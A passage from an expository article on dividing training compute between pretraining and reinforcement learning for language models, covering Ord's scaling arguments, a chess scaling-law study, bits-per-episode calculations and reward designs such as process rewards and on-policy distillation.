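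The 25% applies to whichever resource the developer is short of. If that is processor time, RL should get a quarter of it. If RL took four times as long as pretraining to perform the same number of operations, because generating text leaves processors partly idle, its share of FLOP would then be only about 8%.

### Whether slow RL slows overall progress

When Ord's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that slower scaling of RL need not slow scaling overall. The commenter argued that if developers use both stages at a similar scale, a poor return on RL means only that RL doesn't speed up progress beyond what pretraining would have achieved. The additive formula gives a slightly more favourable result, because RL adds its own b to pretraining's a.

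The same commenter pointed out that this depends on pretraining continuing to scale, and expected natural text to run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. If pretraining stops scaling, the developer gains only b from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. Starting from the 25% share, a gain the size of a GPT generation would then require about 250,000 times as much total training compute, instead of 32 times as much.

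Ord agreed in the discussion that the best allocation includes some RL. He was concerned about the case in which pretraining is slowing, where he thinks companies "lack any current method of effective compute scaling" that relies on one-off training costs. His pessimism therefore depends on both a shallow RL slope and stalled pretraining, and the evidence from 2026 that pretraining has stalled is mixed.

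Another commenter guessed that a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases in RL, rather than Ord's three. That would raise the best RL share to between 33% and 40%, so even a large disagreement about the slopes changes the split only moderately.

### Chess models from pretraining to RL

Measuring the best split directly requires training models with many combinations of pretraining and RL, which would be far too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess.

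The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate worked examples. These examples listed several possible continuations of a game before giving a move, much like a chain of thought. Finally, the models practised chess puzzles with RL and received a reward of 1 only if they found every move of the solution.

Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 pretrained checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The models came in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. This let the researchers compare, for each total compute budget, starting RL early from a weak model with starting it later from a strong one.

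With small compute budgets, it was better to start RL later. Starting early left more compute for RL, but not enough to make up for the weaker pretrained model. The best share of compute for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Part of that rise comes from holding the model's size fixed. A small model can use extra pretraining compute only by training on more games, and it eventually has little left to learn from them.

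### A joint scaling law

To compare models of different sizes, Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to all the runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is the share of puzzles solved with one attempt each, and C_RL is RL compute in FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the score the formula predicts after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The slope g depends on N, the number of parameters, and T, the number of pretraining tokens. The formula describes only the nearly straight middle part of the S-curve.

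Pretraining loss predicted the models' scores after RL very well, and better than it predicted their scores before RL. At the highest level of RL compute, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99, meaning that models with lower loss almost always scored higher. This is consistent with Kaplan's finding that GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but different capabilities, because the chess result compares models after equal amounts of RL.

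More pretraining also made the RL line steeper. In four refits of the formula, each leaving out one model size, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. Tan and colleagues had found steeper slopes in larger models, and the chess results suggest that the amount of pretraining text affects the slope more than model size does.

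Some of this steepening may occur because weak models start on the flat lower part of their S-curves. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models instead had shallow slopes because they were already close to their limit.

The 20-million-parameter models provide stronger evidence, because their runs lasted long enough to estimate the ceiling that RL could eventually reach. More pretraining raised this estimated ceiling, which ranged from 12% to 47%.

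### An optimal share of 20% to 28%

Shen and colleagues then combined their formula with a standard scaling law that predicts loss from model size and training tokens, which let them estimate the results of training plans they had never run. They searched over 13 model sizes and hundreds of budgets, trying about 400 ways to divide each budget.

The best share of compute for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. As in the additive formula, many other splits scored almost as well, but the whole range of good splits moved towards RL as the budget grew.

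These shares also imply the relative slopes. At the best split, the gain from a small percentage increase in a stage's compute is proportional to that stage's share of the total, whether or not the gains from the two stages are additive. If RL's share is 20%, its slope is 25% of pretraining's, and if its share is 28%, its slope is about 39% of pretraining's. Ord estimates this ratio at 33%.

If those slopes held over a wide range, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take about 140,000 to 100 million times more RL compute. The chess results are therefore compatible with Ord's view that RL needs far more compute than pretraining to achieve the same gain, though his sources are so mixed that the agreement with his number could easily be a coincidence. Yet in the same results, the best split still gives RL at least a fifth of the compute.

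There are several reasons not to apply the 28% figure to a frontier language model. Chess has exact rules and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and a model can play it without knowing anything about the world. The formula's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 4.8 percentage points for the 680-million-parameter models when the fit excluded them, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points for the smaller sizes. The search stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest language models use over 100,000 times more.

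The way chess models learn from text may also favour RL. In the fitted law, ten times more training data removed 79% of the loss that more data can reduce, compared with about 48% in the usual estimate for language. The gains from more chess pretraining therefore shrink faster, so more of any further improvement has to come from RL.

Extending the formula to much larger budgets would exaggerate RL's share for another reason. The formula's pretraining term levels off because loss has a minimum, but its RL term keeps rising forever, even though real RL curves level off too.

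Shen and colleagues counted FLOP rather than hardware time because running time depends on how well engineers have optimised each stage. For a company that pays for processors by the hour, the best RL share of FLOP may be smaller than the study suggests.

### The same pattern in a maths model

Shen and colleagues also tested part of their result on language. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and saved 14 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with RL on about 25,000 maths problems.

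As in chess, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the RL slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This makes it less likely that the link between pretraining and RL is specific to chess. But the researchers tested only one model size and didn't estimate the best split, so the 20% to 28% range is still supported only by the chess results.

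### When more compute favours a smaller RL share

The optimal share of compute for RL does not necessarily keep rising with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simpler system mathematically. In this system, pretraining teaches a network which features of its input matter, supervised fine-tuning corrects every decision it makes, and RL rewards it only if it gets a whole sequence of decisions right.

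In the model, RL depends on the earlier stages because an episode earns a reward only if every decision is correct. With six decisions in a row and 60% accuracy on each, only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of episodes earn a reward, compared with 53% at 90% accuracy. RL therefore starts with a long period of almost no progress, and better training in the earlier stages shortens it.

When Patel and colleagues optimised pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL together, pretraining received the most compute at every budget. The RL share first rose with the budget and then fell. For a fixed amount of pretraining, larger budgets favoured supervised fine-tuning, because it raised the accuracy that RL could eventually reach. If the examples contained more errors, it was best to shift compute from supervised fine-tuning back to RL.

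The chess study could not have found this effect, because it used the same amount of supervised fine-tuning in every run. Results from single-layer networks are little guide to the right proportions for a large language model. But they show that the best share of compute for RL can shrink when a developer has another good way to prepare the model, and that dividing compute between only pretraining and RL may leave out an important option.

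### Reliability and range

The best split also depends on how many attempts the finished model gets. In the chess study, RL raised the single-attempt success rate throughout, but the success rate with up to 16 attempts (pass@16) stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more.

A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Raising the chance per attempt to 60% triples the model's success with one attempt but only raises pass@16 to almost 100%. A developer that can generate many answers and check them easily therefore has less reason to spend compute on RL.

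RL can do more than make models more consistent. Shen and colleagues examined how it changed the probability of each chess move in one 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. In other hard positions, it raised the probability of the most likely wrong move.

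In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After supervised fine-tuning and 750 steps of RL, the right move was the most probable, although another wrong move kept substantial probability. A single sharpening factor applied to every position explained about 17% of the changes, but it would have explained most of them if RL had only exaggerated the model's existing preferences. Pass@16 stays flat at least partly because RL's discoveries on some puzzles offset the errors it reinforces on others.

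The flat result may also depend on the training recipe, since all the chess models had supervised fine-tuning before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning mainly concentrated the model's output on answers it already gave.

How much RL improves a model also depends on the difficulty of the problems it trains on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, because the models could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. When RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally,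 pass@128 rose on those problems and on even harder ones.

### Which stage deserves the credit

If pretraining makes RL more productive, the gain from extra RL depends on how much pretraining the model has had. Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark. Ten times more RL compute would raise the score to 25%, ten times more pretraining compute would raise it to 35%, and both together would raise it to 46%. The extra RL adds 5 points with the original pretraining and 11 with the larger pretraining run. The extra pretraining adds 15 points without the extra RL and 21 with it. Six of the 26 points gained come from the combination, and any division of those six between the two stages is arbitrary.

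This weakens Ord's comparison in one respect, because the o1 chart gives the slope of RL for only one base model, with one amount of pretraining. If larger language models behave like the chess and maths models, a better base model would produce a steeper RL slope, so the o1 chart would underestimate the return on RL after the next large pretraining run. But getting the steeper slope would require more pretraining compute, so it would not help a developer whose pretraining has stalled.

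In some cases, no amount of one stage can replace the other. Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL could carry reasoning skills over to word problems with an unfamiliar setting. RL failed when problems in that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, the same RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had used only two.

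RL may in turn teach skills that existing text doesn't contain. The commenter who expected text to run out imagined a case in which RL should get only 5% of compute for abilities that either stage can teach. RL could still get 70% of the total, because developers would use it for the growing number of tasks that a model can learn only by practising. Those percentages are guesses, but the formulas do leave out any skill that only one stage can teach, because they treat capability as one score that both stages raise.

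## How many bits a training episode can teach

Charts and scaling laws show how much models gain from extra RL, but not why the gain should be smaller than in pretraining. Ord offered an explanation in September 2025, a month before his essay on OpenAI's slopes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he estimated that an hour of RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

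### Measuring information by surprise

Information theory measures how much an observer learns from an event by how surprising the event is. An event the observer expected with probability p supplies −log₂(p) bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and supplies 1 bit. An event with probability 1/8 supplies 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and an event the observer was certain of supplies none.

A pass-or-fail episode has two possible results, so its average information is the surprise of each result weighted by how often it occurs. This average is called the entropy, H:

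H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proves that it peaks at 1 bit when the pass rate, p, is 0.5. If four attempts in a group of eight succeed, each attempt carries 1 bit on average. With two successes the average is 0.81 bits, and with one it is 0.54.

The scores of k attempts at one problem can therefore supply at most k × H(p) bits, a limit that *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) also uses. For maths problems the true limit is lower, because attempts that reach the same final answer always get the same score. Suppose 16 attempts produce four different answers. The checker can accept one of the four or reject them all, so there are five possible results, and the group supplies at most log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits rather than 16. Ord allows 1 bit for every episode, so his estimate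 favours RL on such problems.

### Ord's count

Pretraining gives the model the correct next token at every position. Without any information about that token, a model would give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The correct token would then supply 15.6 bits with GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 16.6 bits with GPT-4's 100,000. Ord uses 16 bits as the maximum.

The information each token supplies soon falls to about 11 bits on average, once a model has learned how common each token is. A well-trained model can also use the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token then supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining, including the end. Observing an event with a probability of one in eight supplies the same amount of information.

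Ord had to estimate the length of RL episodes because the leading companies seldom publish it. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem and the May 2025 version about 23,000, so he took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for models of o1's era. For longer tasks, he used figures from METR, which had allowed o3 about 16 million tokens, including input, for each task in its HCAST suite. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that such an episode has about 1 million output tokens.

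A pretraining run supplies about 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens, while an RL episode of the same length supplies at most 1.

| Length of one episode | Most information per token in RL | How many times less than pretraining's 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.002 bits | 1,500 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 bits | 3,000,000 |

Ord doesn't show how he got his range of 1,000 to 1,000,000, but the table may explain it. He notes that developers began RL with shorter episodes, which gave more information per token. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started at around 500 tokens, which puts it near the bottom of the range. The top of the range matches the million-token episode, if 3,000,000 is rounded to the nearest power of ten. In his paper on the slopes, Ord says RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, which fits the 10,000-token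 episode.

The table compares RL and pretraining per token, and the gap per processor-hour is probably wider. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that generating text takes much more processor time than reading it, because memory speed limits how fast the processors can work. If RL took four times as long as pretraining to process the same number of tokens, the ratio of 30,000 would become 120,000 per processor-hour.

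R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its accuracy scores contained at most 5.3 million bits in total, or about 0.7 megabytes. Ten trillion tokens of pretraining text, at 3 bits per token, contain 30 trillion bits, or nearly 4 terabytes.

### Upper limits and actual learning

All these figures are upper limits. As Ord acknowledges, a higher limit for pretraining doesn't prove that a model learns more from it, because the model might fail to use most of the information it receives.

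As a rough check, Ord compares his estimate of the information supplied per token with GPT-4's storage capacity. He estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which could store about 30 trillion bits at 32 bits each, and that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, the same as his estimate of the information supplied. Ord is surprised by how well the two agree, but the agreement is weak evidence because the model may have room for far more than it has learned. Counting 16 bits per parameter instead of 32 would also halve the storage figure.

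His next step is more persuasive because it doesn't assume that the model uses its storage well. If pretraining taught no more per token than a million-token episode can, GPT-4 would have learned less than 1 bit from every million tokens of text. Over 10 trillion tokens, that is at most 10 million bits, or 1 bit for every 100,000 parameters. A model that can recite long passages and answer questions on thousands of subjects must have learned far more.

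Some of the 3 bits teach the model nothing it can use again. For example, a model can't learn to predict a stranger's telephone number from the sentence before it, but the surprise of each digit still counts toward the total. If nine-tenths of the 3 bits were of this kind, pretraining would supply 0.3 useful bits per token, and the ratio for 10,000-token episodes would fall from 30,000 to 3,000, which would still leave RL far behind.

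Ord's limit also applies only when the reward is pass or fail. A score for partial success could carry more than 1 bit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

### Patel's second factor

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the length of episodes is only half of the problem. He separated the information gained per unit of compute into two parts:

bits/FLOP = samples/FLOP × bits/sample

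A sample is one token in pretraining and one complete episode in RL. Long episodes reduce the number of samples per unit of compute, because each sample takes more compute. Patel's addition concerns the number of bits per sample. An episode supplies a full bit only when the model has an even chance of passing, and for much of training its chance may be far from even.

To isolate this effect, Patel imagined a task whose answer is a single token, so that an episode takes no more compute than a token of pretraining. In supervised learning, which includes pretraining, the model is told the correct answer and learns −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability it had given that answer. In RL, the model guesses and finds out only whether it was right, so it learns H(p) bits on average.

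| Pass rate, p | Supervised learning, −log₂(p) | RL, H(p) | Supervised ÷ RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits | 82 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits | 92,000 |

At a pass rate of 0.01, a success supplies 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts. Each failure supplies about 0.015 bits, because the model was already expected to fail. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. An untrained model guessing among 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of roughly 0.00001. At that rate, RL supplies almost no information, even though this is when the correct answer would teach the model the most.

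Supervised learning has an advantage because someone else has already found the answer. A developer could instead let the model search for correct answers and then train it to imitate them. At a pass rate of 0.01, each correct answer would supply 6.6 bits but take about 100 attempts to find, so the model would gain 0.066 bits per attempt, slightly less than it would from RL.

### Why a logarithmic axis makes RL look worse

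Plotting pass rates on a linear axis from 0 to 1 makes RL look good, because it supplies at least half a bit at pass rates between 11% and 89%, which is 78% of the axis. Patel considered this misleading and used a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase in pass rate takes up the same width. On a logarithmic axis from 0.00001 to 1, the same range takes up only 18% of the width, near the right-hand end.

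He justified this by arguing that, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. If so, a model would spend most of its training at pass rates where RL teaches it almost nothing.

Several readers questioned this, because scaling laws describe loss or error rates, not pass rates. For a one-token answer, the loss in bits is −log₂(p), where p is the pass rate. Raising the pass rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cuts the loss by a fifth, from 16.6 bits to 13.3. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the loss. If loss follows a power law, halving it takes about three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as cutting it by a fifth. The lowest pass rates would therefore take up a smaller share of training than they do on Patel's axis.

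RL on language models starts from a base model that can already solve some of the problems. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. If every problem had the average pass rate, each attempt would have supplied 0.62 bits at the start and 0.76 at the end. Those figures are too high for an exam that mixes problems the model always solves with others it never does, but they suggest that Patel's second factor mattered little for DeepSeek compared with the length of its episodes.

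The second factor matters more when the pass rate is very low or very high. If a developer trains a model on million-token tasks that it completes 1% of the time, the developer gets one bit from every 12 million tokens, compared with one from every million at a pass rate of 50%. Ord notes that high pass rates cause the same difficulty, and that many practical uses require a model to be right more than 99% of the time. One bit takes 12 episodes at a pass rate of 99%, and 88 at 99.9%.

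### Corrections from Patel's readers

A reader called Yorwba pointed out that RL can't teach more than supervised learning once a model is usually right, although the first row of the table seems to show that it does. Patel, who had said that it does at pass rates above 50%, was comparing two different quantities. The figure for supervised learning is the surprise of one particular answer turning out to be correct, while the figure for RL is an average over both possible results.

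A fair comparison averages over all the answers that might be correct. Another reader worked through a case with three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Being told the correct answer supplies, on average,

0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 1.49 bits

In RL, the model samples an answer according to its own probabilities and then receives feedback on whether that answer was right. The feedback provides 1 bit on average if the model sampled the first answer, 0.88 bits for the second and 0.72 for the third. Weighted by how often the model samples each answer, the average is 0.91 bits.

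In this comparison, RL can never supply more bits than supervised learning, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether a guess was right. With only two possible answers, the methods supply the same number of bits, because ruling out one answer reveals the other. At a pass rate of 0.9, both would then supply 0.47 bits, rather than the 0.15 the table gives for supervised learning.

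The correction removes RL's apparent advantage at high pass rates and hardly changes the figures at low ones, so it strengthens Patel's conclusion. But it applies only where somebody can supply the correct answer. For many tasks that developers use in RL, no text exists that shows the model what to do at each step, so a verdict on the model's attempt is the only training signal available.

Lukas Berglund corrected a different part of the argument. Patel had originally treated the number of attempts needed as an extra problem on top of the low entropy. An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Berglund noted that H(p) already accounts for this, since it is low because most guesses fail. Patel rewrote the passage to make a separate point about noise. At low pass rates, most batches of attempts contain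 no success, and the occasional success has a large effect on the model. These erratic updates make training less efficient even when the average information is the same.

### A constant penalty and the slope

Ord's paper on the slopes links the two arguments. Ord estimates that RL needs a millionfold increase in compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, and writes that this fits with RL's "extreme information inefficiency". A commenter named Jacob replied that this explanation has the wrong shape.

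Suppose that RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to supply the same information, and that the score depends only on the information supplied. If pretraining follows

score = constant + s × log₁₀(C)

then RL follows

score = constant + s × log₁₀(C ÷ 10,000) = constant − 4s + s × log₁₀(C)

The RL line lies four orders of magnitude to the right, but its slope is still s. A larger constant penalty would not change the slope; the line becomes shallower only if the penalty grows during training.

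An earlier experiment gives this objection some indirect support. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct label. They then made learning harder by sharing the credit for each reward among unrelated earlier decisions. They spread the credit over 1 to 256 steps.

Spreading the credit mostly changed the coefficient in the relationship between compute and the best network size, with little effect on the exponent. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the line moved without tilting much. This result concerns the best network size, not the score a network reaches, and Hilton and colleagues warn that their exponents are uncertain. The result still fits Jacob's point that a fixed loss of information tends to shift a scaling curve.

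Jacob suggested three ways in which the penalty might grow during RL. The first is that as a model becomes more accurate, its results become more predictable and so provide less information. This is a poor explanation for o1, whose accuracy on the RL chart rose from about 33% to 66%. Those pass rates are equally far from 50%, so an episode supplies about 0.92 bits at both. Pretraining also becomes less informative as the model improves, falling from 16 bits per token to 3, and in RL a developer can counter the effect by switching to harder problems.

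Another possibility is overfitting. As a model adapts to its training problems, each further episode may teach it less about the benchmark. Jacob thought this was probably reducing the returns to RL at the time, but expected the effect to fade. While RL compute was cheap, companies had found it easier to add compute than to collect better problems. He expected them to put more effort into the problems as compute became the larger expense, which should move the slope some way back towards that of pretraining.

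The remaining possibility, that episodes get longer, clearly counts against RL, because a pass-or-fail episode supplies at most 1 bit however many tokens it takes.

### Ord's square-root argument

Ord agreed that the information argument didn't quite explain the slopes, and said he had meant only to connect two large inefficiencies. He then addressed the point about length. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its performance improved, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also describes this. Ord read DeepSeek's chart as showing an almost straight-line increase from about 500 tokens per attempt to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or roughly one more token per step.

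If length increases in proportion to the number of steps, step 2,000 costs twice as much as step 1,000. The total compute after n steps is the sum of a steadily rising series:

C ∝ 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n ≈ n²/2

The number of steps therefore grows only as the square root of compute. A developer who spends 100 times more compute gets 10 times more steps, and so only 10 times more bits. If the score rises by a fixed amount s with each tenfold increase in steps, then

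score = constant + s × log₁₀(√C) = constant + (s/2) × log₁₀(C)

which has half the slope. Jacob agreed with the calculation and generalised it. If length grows as the number of steps to the power m, the slope is divided by m + 1. With constant length, m is 0 and the slope doesn't change. Developers could therefore recover some of the lost slope by controlling the length of episodes, though Jacob thought they had less reason to bother when they were shorter of good problems than of compute.

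R1-Zero itself had not quite reached the square-root stage, because its attempts began at 500 tokens and not at zero. Using Ord's reading of the chart, and assuming that compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the cost of ten times more steps changes as follows:

| Training steps | Tokens per attempt | Compute for ten times more steps | Slope divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 800 | 585 to 1,350 | 17× | 1.2 |
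| 800 to 8,000 | 1,350 to 9,000 | 51× | 1.7 |
| 8,000 to 80,000 (extrapolated) | 9,000 to 85,500 | 91× | 2.0 |

Early in the run, longer answers barely affected the slope. The full halving appears only if the trend continues well beyond the data, to attempts of more than 80,000 tokens.

### Whether episodes keep getting longer

Other training runs suggest that answers needn't keep getting longer. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, answers in the Light-R1 project settled at about 9,000 tokens, although the limit was 24,000. In the DAPO project they settled at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000. Once the length settles, compute again grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the penalty becomes a constant that doesn't change the slope.

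Other teams deliberately lengthened the answers. DeepScaleR raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved at each stage. Skywork-OR1 went up to 32,000. These developers evidently thought the longer episodes were worth the extra compute. The survey's examples are much smaller projects than the training of a frontier model.

Newer models can also do the same work with fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million in December. Those figures are for finished models, but a model that reasons more concisely should also have shorter training episodes on problems of the same difficulty.

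Ord is concerned because he expects developers to train on ever longer tasks. He cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, tasks become 3.3 times longer each year. If tokens per episode increased in proportion and RL compute grew fourfold a year, almost all the additional compute would go into longer episodes, and the number of episodes would rise by only about 20% a year.

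If the doubling time for task length fell below six months, tasks would lengthen faster than compute grew, and the developer would run fewer episodes each year. But tokens per episode may increase more slowly than task length, and RL compute may grow more than fourfold a year.

### A factor of two, not three

Even if episodes do lengthen linearly, the square-root argument explains only part of Ord's estimate. If RL had half the slope of pretraining, as that argument implies, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord's figure of a million requires a third of the slope, so longer episodes would leave a factor of 100 unexplained.

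That factor comes from Ord's assumption that inference compute is less productive than pretraining compute. He observed that if the two were equally productive, RL would need only twice as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, and longer episodes could explain the whole difference. Under Jacob's guess of 1.5 to 2 times as many, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. Jacob added that RL and pretraining might be closer still if episodes had a fixed length.

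The argument also assumes that each tenfold increase in RL steps raises the score by as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Counting bits doesn't support this assumption, because it limits how much information a model receives but not how much each bit raises the score. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL's few bits are much better targeted than pretraining's.

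Finally, Ord's calculation counts longer answers only as extra compute, although they also raise the score. If the length of o1's answers had grown as the square root of compute, it would have roughly tripled with each tenfold increase, which alone would account for nearly the whole RL slope. The answers probably lengthened more slowly, in which case the square-root argument explains less of the shallow slope on the chart that prompted it.

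## Ways to get more than one bit from an episode

Ord's limit of one bit per episode assumes a reward with only two values, pass and fail. Developers can get more information by giving partial credit, scoring individual steps or tokens, or using text feedback such as error messages. They can also choose tasks that come closer to providing the full bit.

### Partial credit

A coding problem with ten tests has 11 possible scores, so rewarding the share of tests passed supplies at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits. With 100 tests, the limit is 6.7 bits, about 1/4,500 of what pretraining supplies over 10,000 tokens.

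Partial credit helps most when the model never fully succeeds, because an attempt that passes seven tests still gets a higher reward than one that passes three. It adds little computation, since the tests run anyway. The drawback is that a program can earn nearly full marks while ignoring the one hard case.

For maths, one of the reward schemes in *ScalePRM* (2025) adds the share of correct steps to the verdict on the whole solution. A trained model judges the steps, so the extra bits are only as reliable as its judgements.

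### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning separately. If step 12 of 20 is wrong, it can receive a low score without lowering the scores of the first 11. Twenty right-or-wrong scores could supply up to 20 bits.

People can label the steps, but this is too expensive on a large scale. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic method that samples several continuations from each step and scores the step by the share that reach the right answer. For an attempt with 20 steps, sampling eight continuations from each step produces 160 continuations, which use about as much compute as 80 complete attempts because they start halfway through on average. Each continuation supplies at most one bit, so the extra information comes from running more episodes. The method saves compute only if the developer can use the labels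 to train a scorer for many later attempts.

Labels for individual steps are becoming easier to produce. The method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how much each step raises the model's probability for the right answer relative to a wrong one. This requires no continuations and reduces the compute needed for labelling by more than 80%. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole. The scorer judged every step, then predicted the overall result, and was rewarded only for the prediction. Because careful checking of steps improves the prediction, RL improved the checking too.

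In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance of success. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 50% scores +0.2, even if the attempt later fails. They estimated this chance with a different model from the one being trained, because the trained model's own estimates lead to the same update as outcome rewards alone. A very strong model doesn't work either. It can recover from almost any step, so its estimates don't separate good steps from bad ones.

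With a suitable model and a scorer that judged each step, RL needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with a scorer that judged only outcomes, and accuracy was over 6% higher. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved accuracy by only 1–2%. The saving in samples doesn't account for the attempts needed to train the step scorer.

Theorists disagree less than they seem to about how much data step scores can save. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step scores by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, provided the training data cover the kinds of steps the final model will take. That factor can be large, since the bound allows the data needed to grow with the cube of the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap within this bound, in which learning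 from step scores takes fewer examples by a factor of about n ÷ log n for n steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

### Predicting the outcome early

A value function estimates the chance that an unfinished attempt will succeed. A developer can use it to abandon attempts that look hopeless. Stopping half of all 10,000-token attempts after 2,000 tokens would reduce the average length to 6,000, so the developer could run 1.7 times as many episodes with the same compute. The developer can also give more credit to tokens at which the estimated chance rises. But a value function learns from the results of earlier episodes, so it makes better use of the bits in those results without adding new ones.

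DeepSeek tried using a value function to guide a tree search, as AlphaZero does. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and limiting how many the search explored could leave it stuck on poor solutions. An accurate value function was also hard to train. *DeepSearch* (2025) later reported success with tree search during the RL of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found that assigning credit separately to each branching point helped. This is encouraging, but DeepSeek ran into difficulties when it tried to scale the method up.

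### Tasks near a 50% pass rate

Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty can bring the information from each episode closer to the one-bit limit, but not above it. This increases the information per episode about twelvefold if the tasks they replace had a pass rate of 1%, but only about twofold if that pass rate was 10%.

In games, self-play automatically keeps the win rate near one half, because the player faces an equally good opponent that improves at the same rate. Most tasks have no opponent, so developers must find or generate harder problems as the model improves, as both Cursor and Zeng et al. did. Developers also use compute on attempts at problems that turn out to be too easy or too hard.

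### A teacher that scores every token

A stronger model can supply much more information than a pass-or-fail checker. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses this reward:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

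If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3; if they agree, the reward is zero. Because every token gets a reward, the amount of feedback grows with the length of the attempt. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which takes much less time than writing one.

In one example, the right answer depended on noticing that ice cubes melt in a frying pan, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The phrases that steered the reasoning toward the mistake received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

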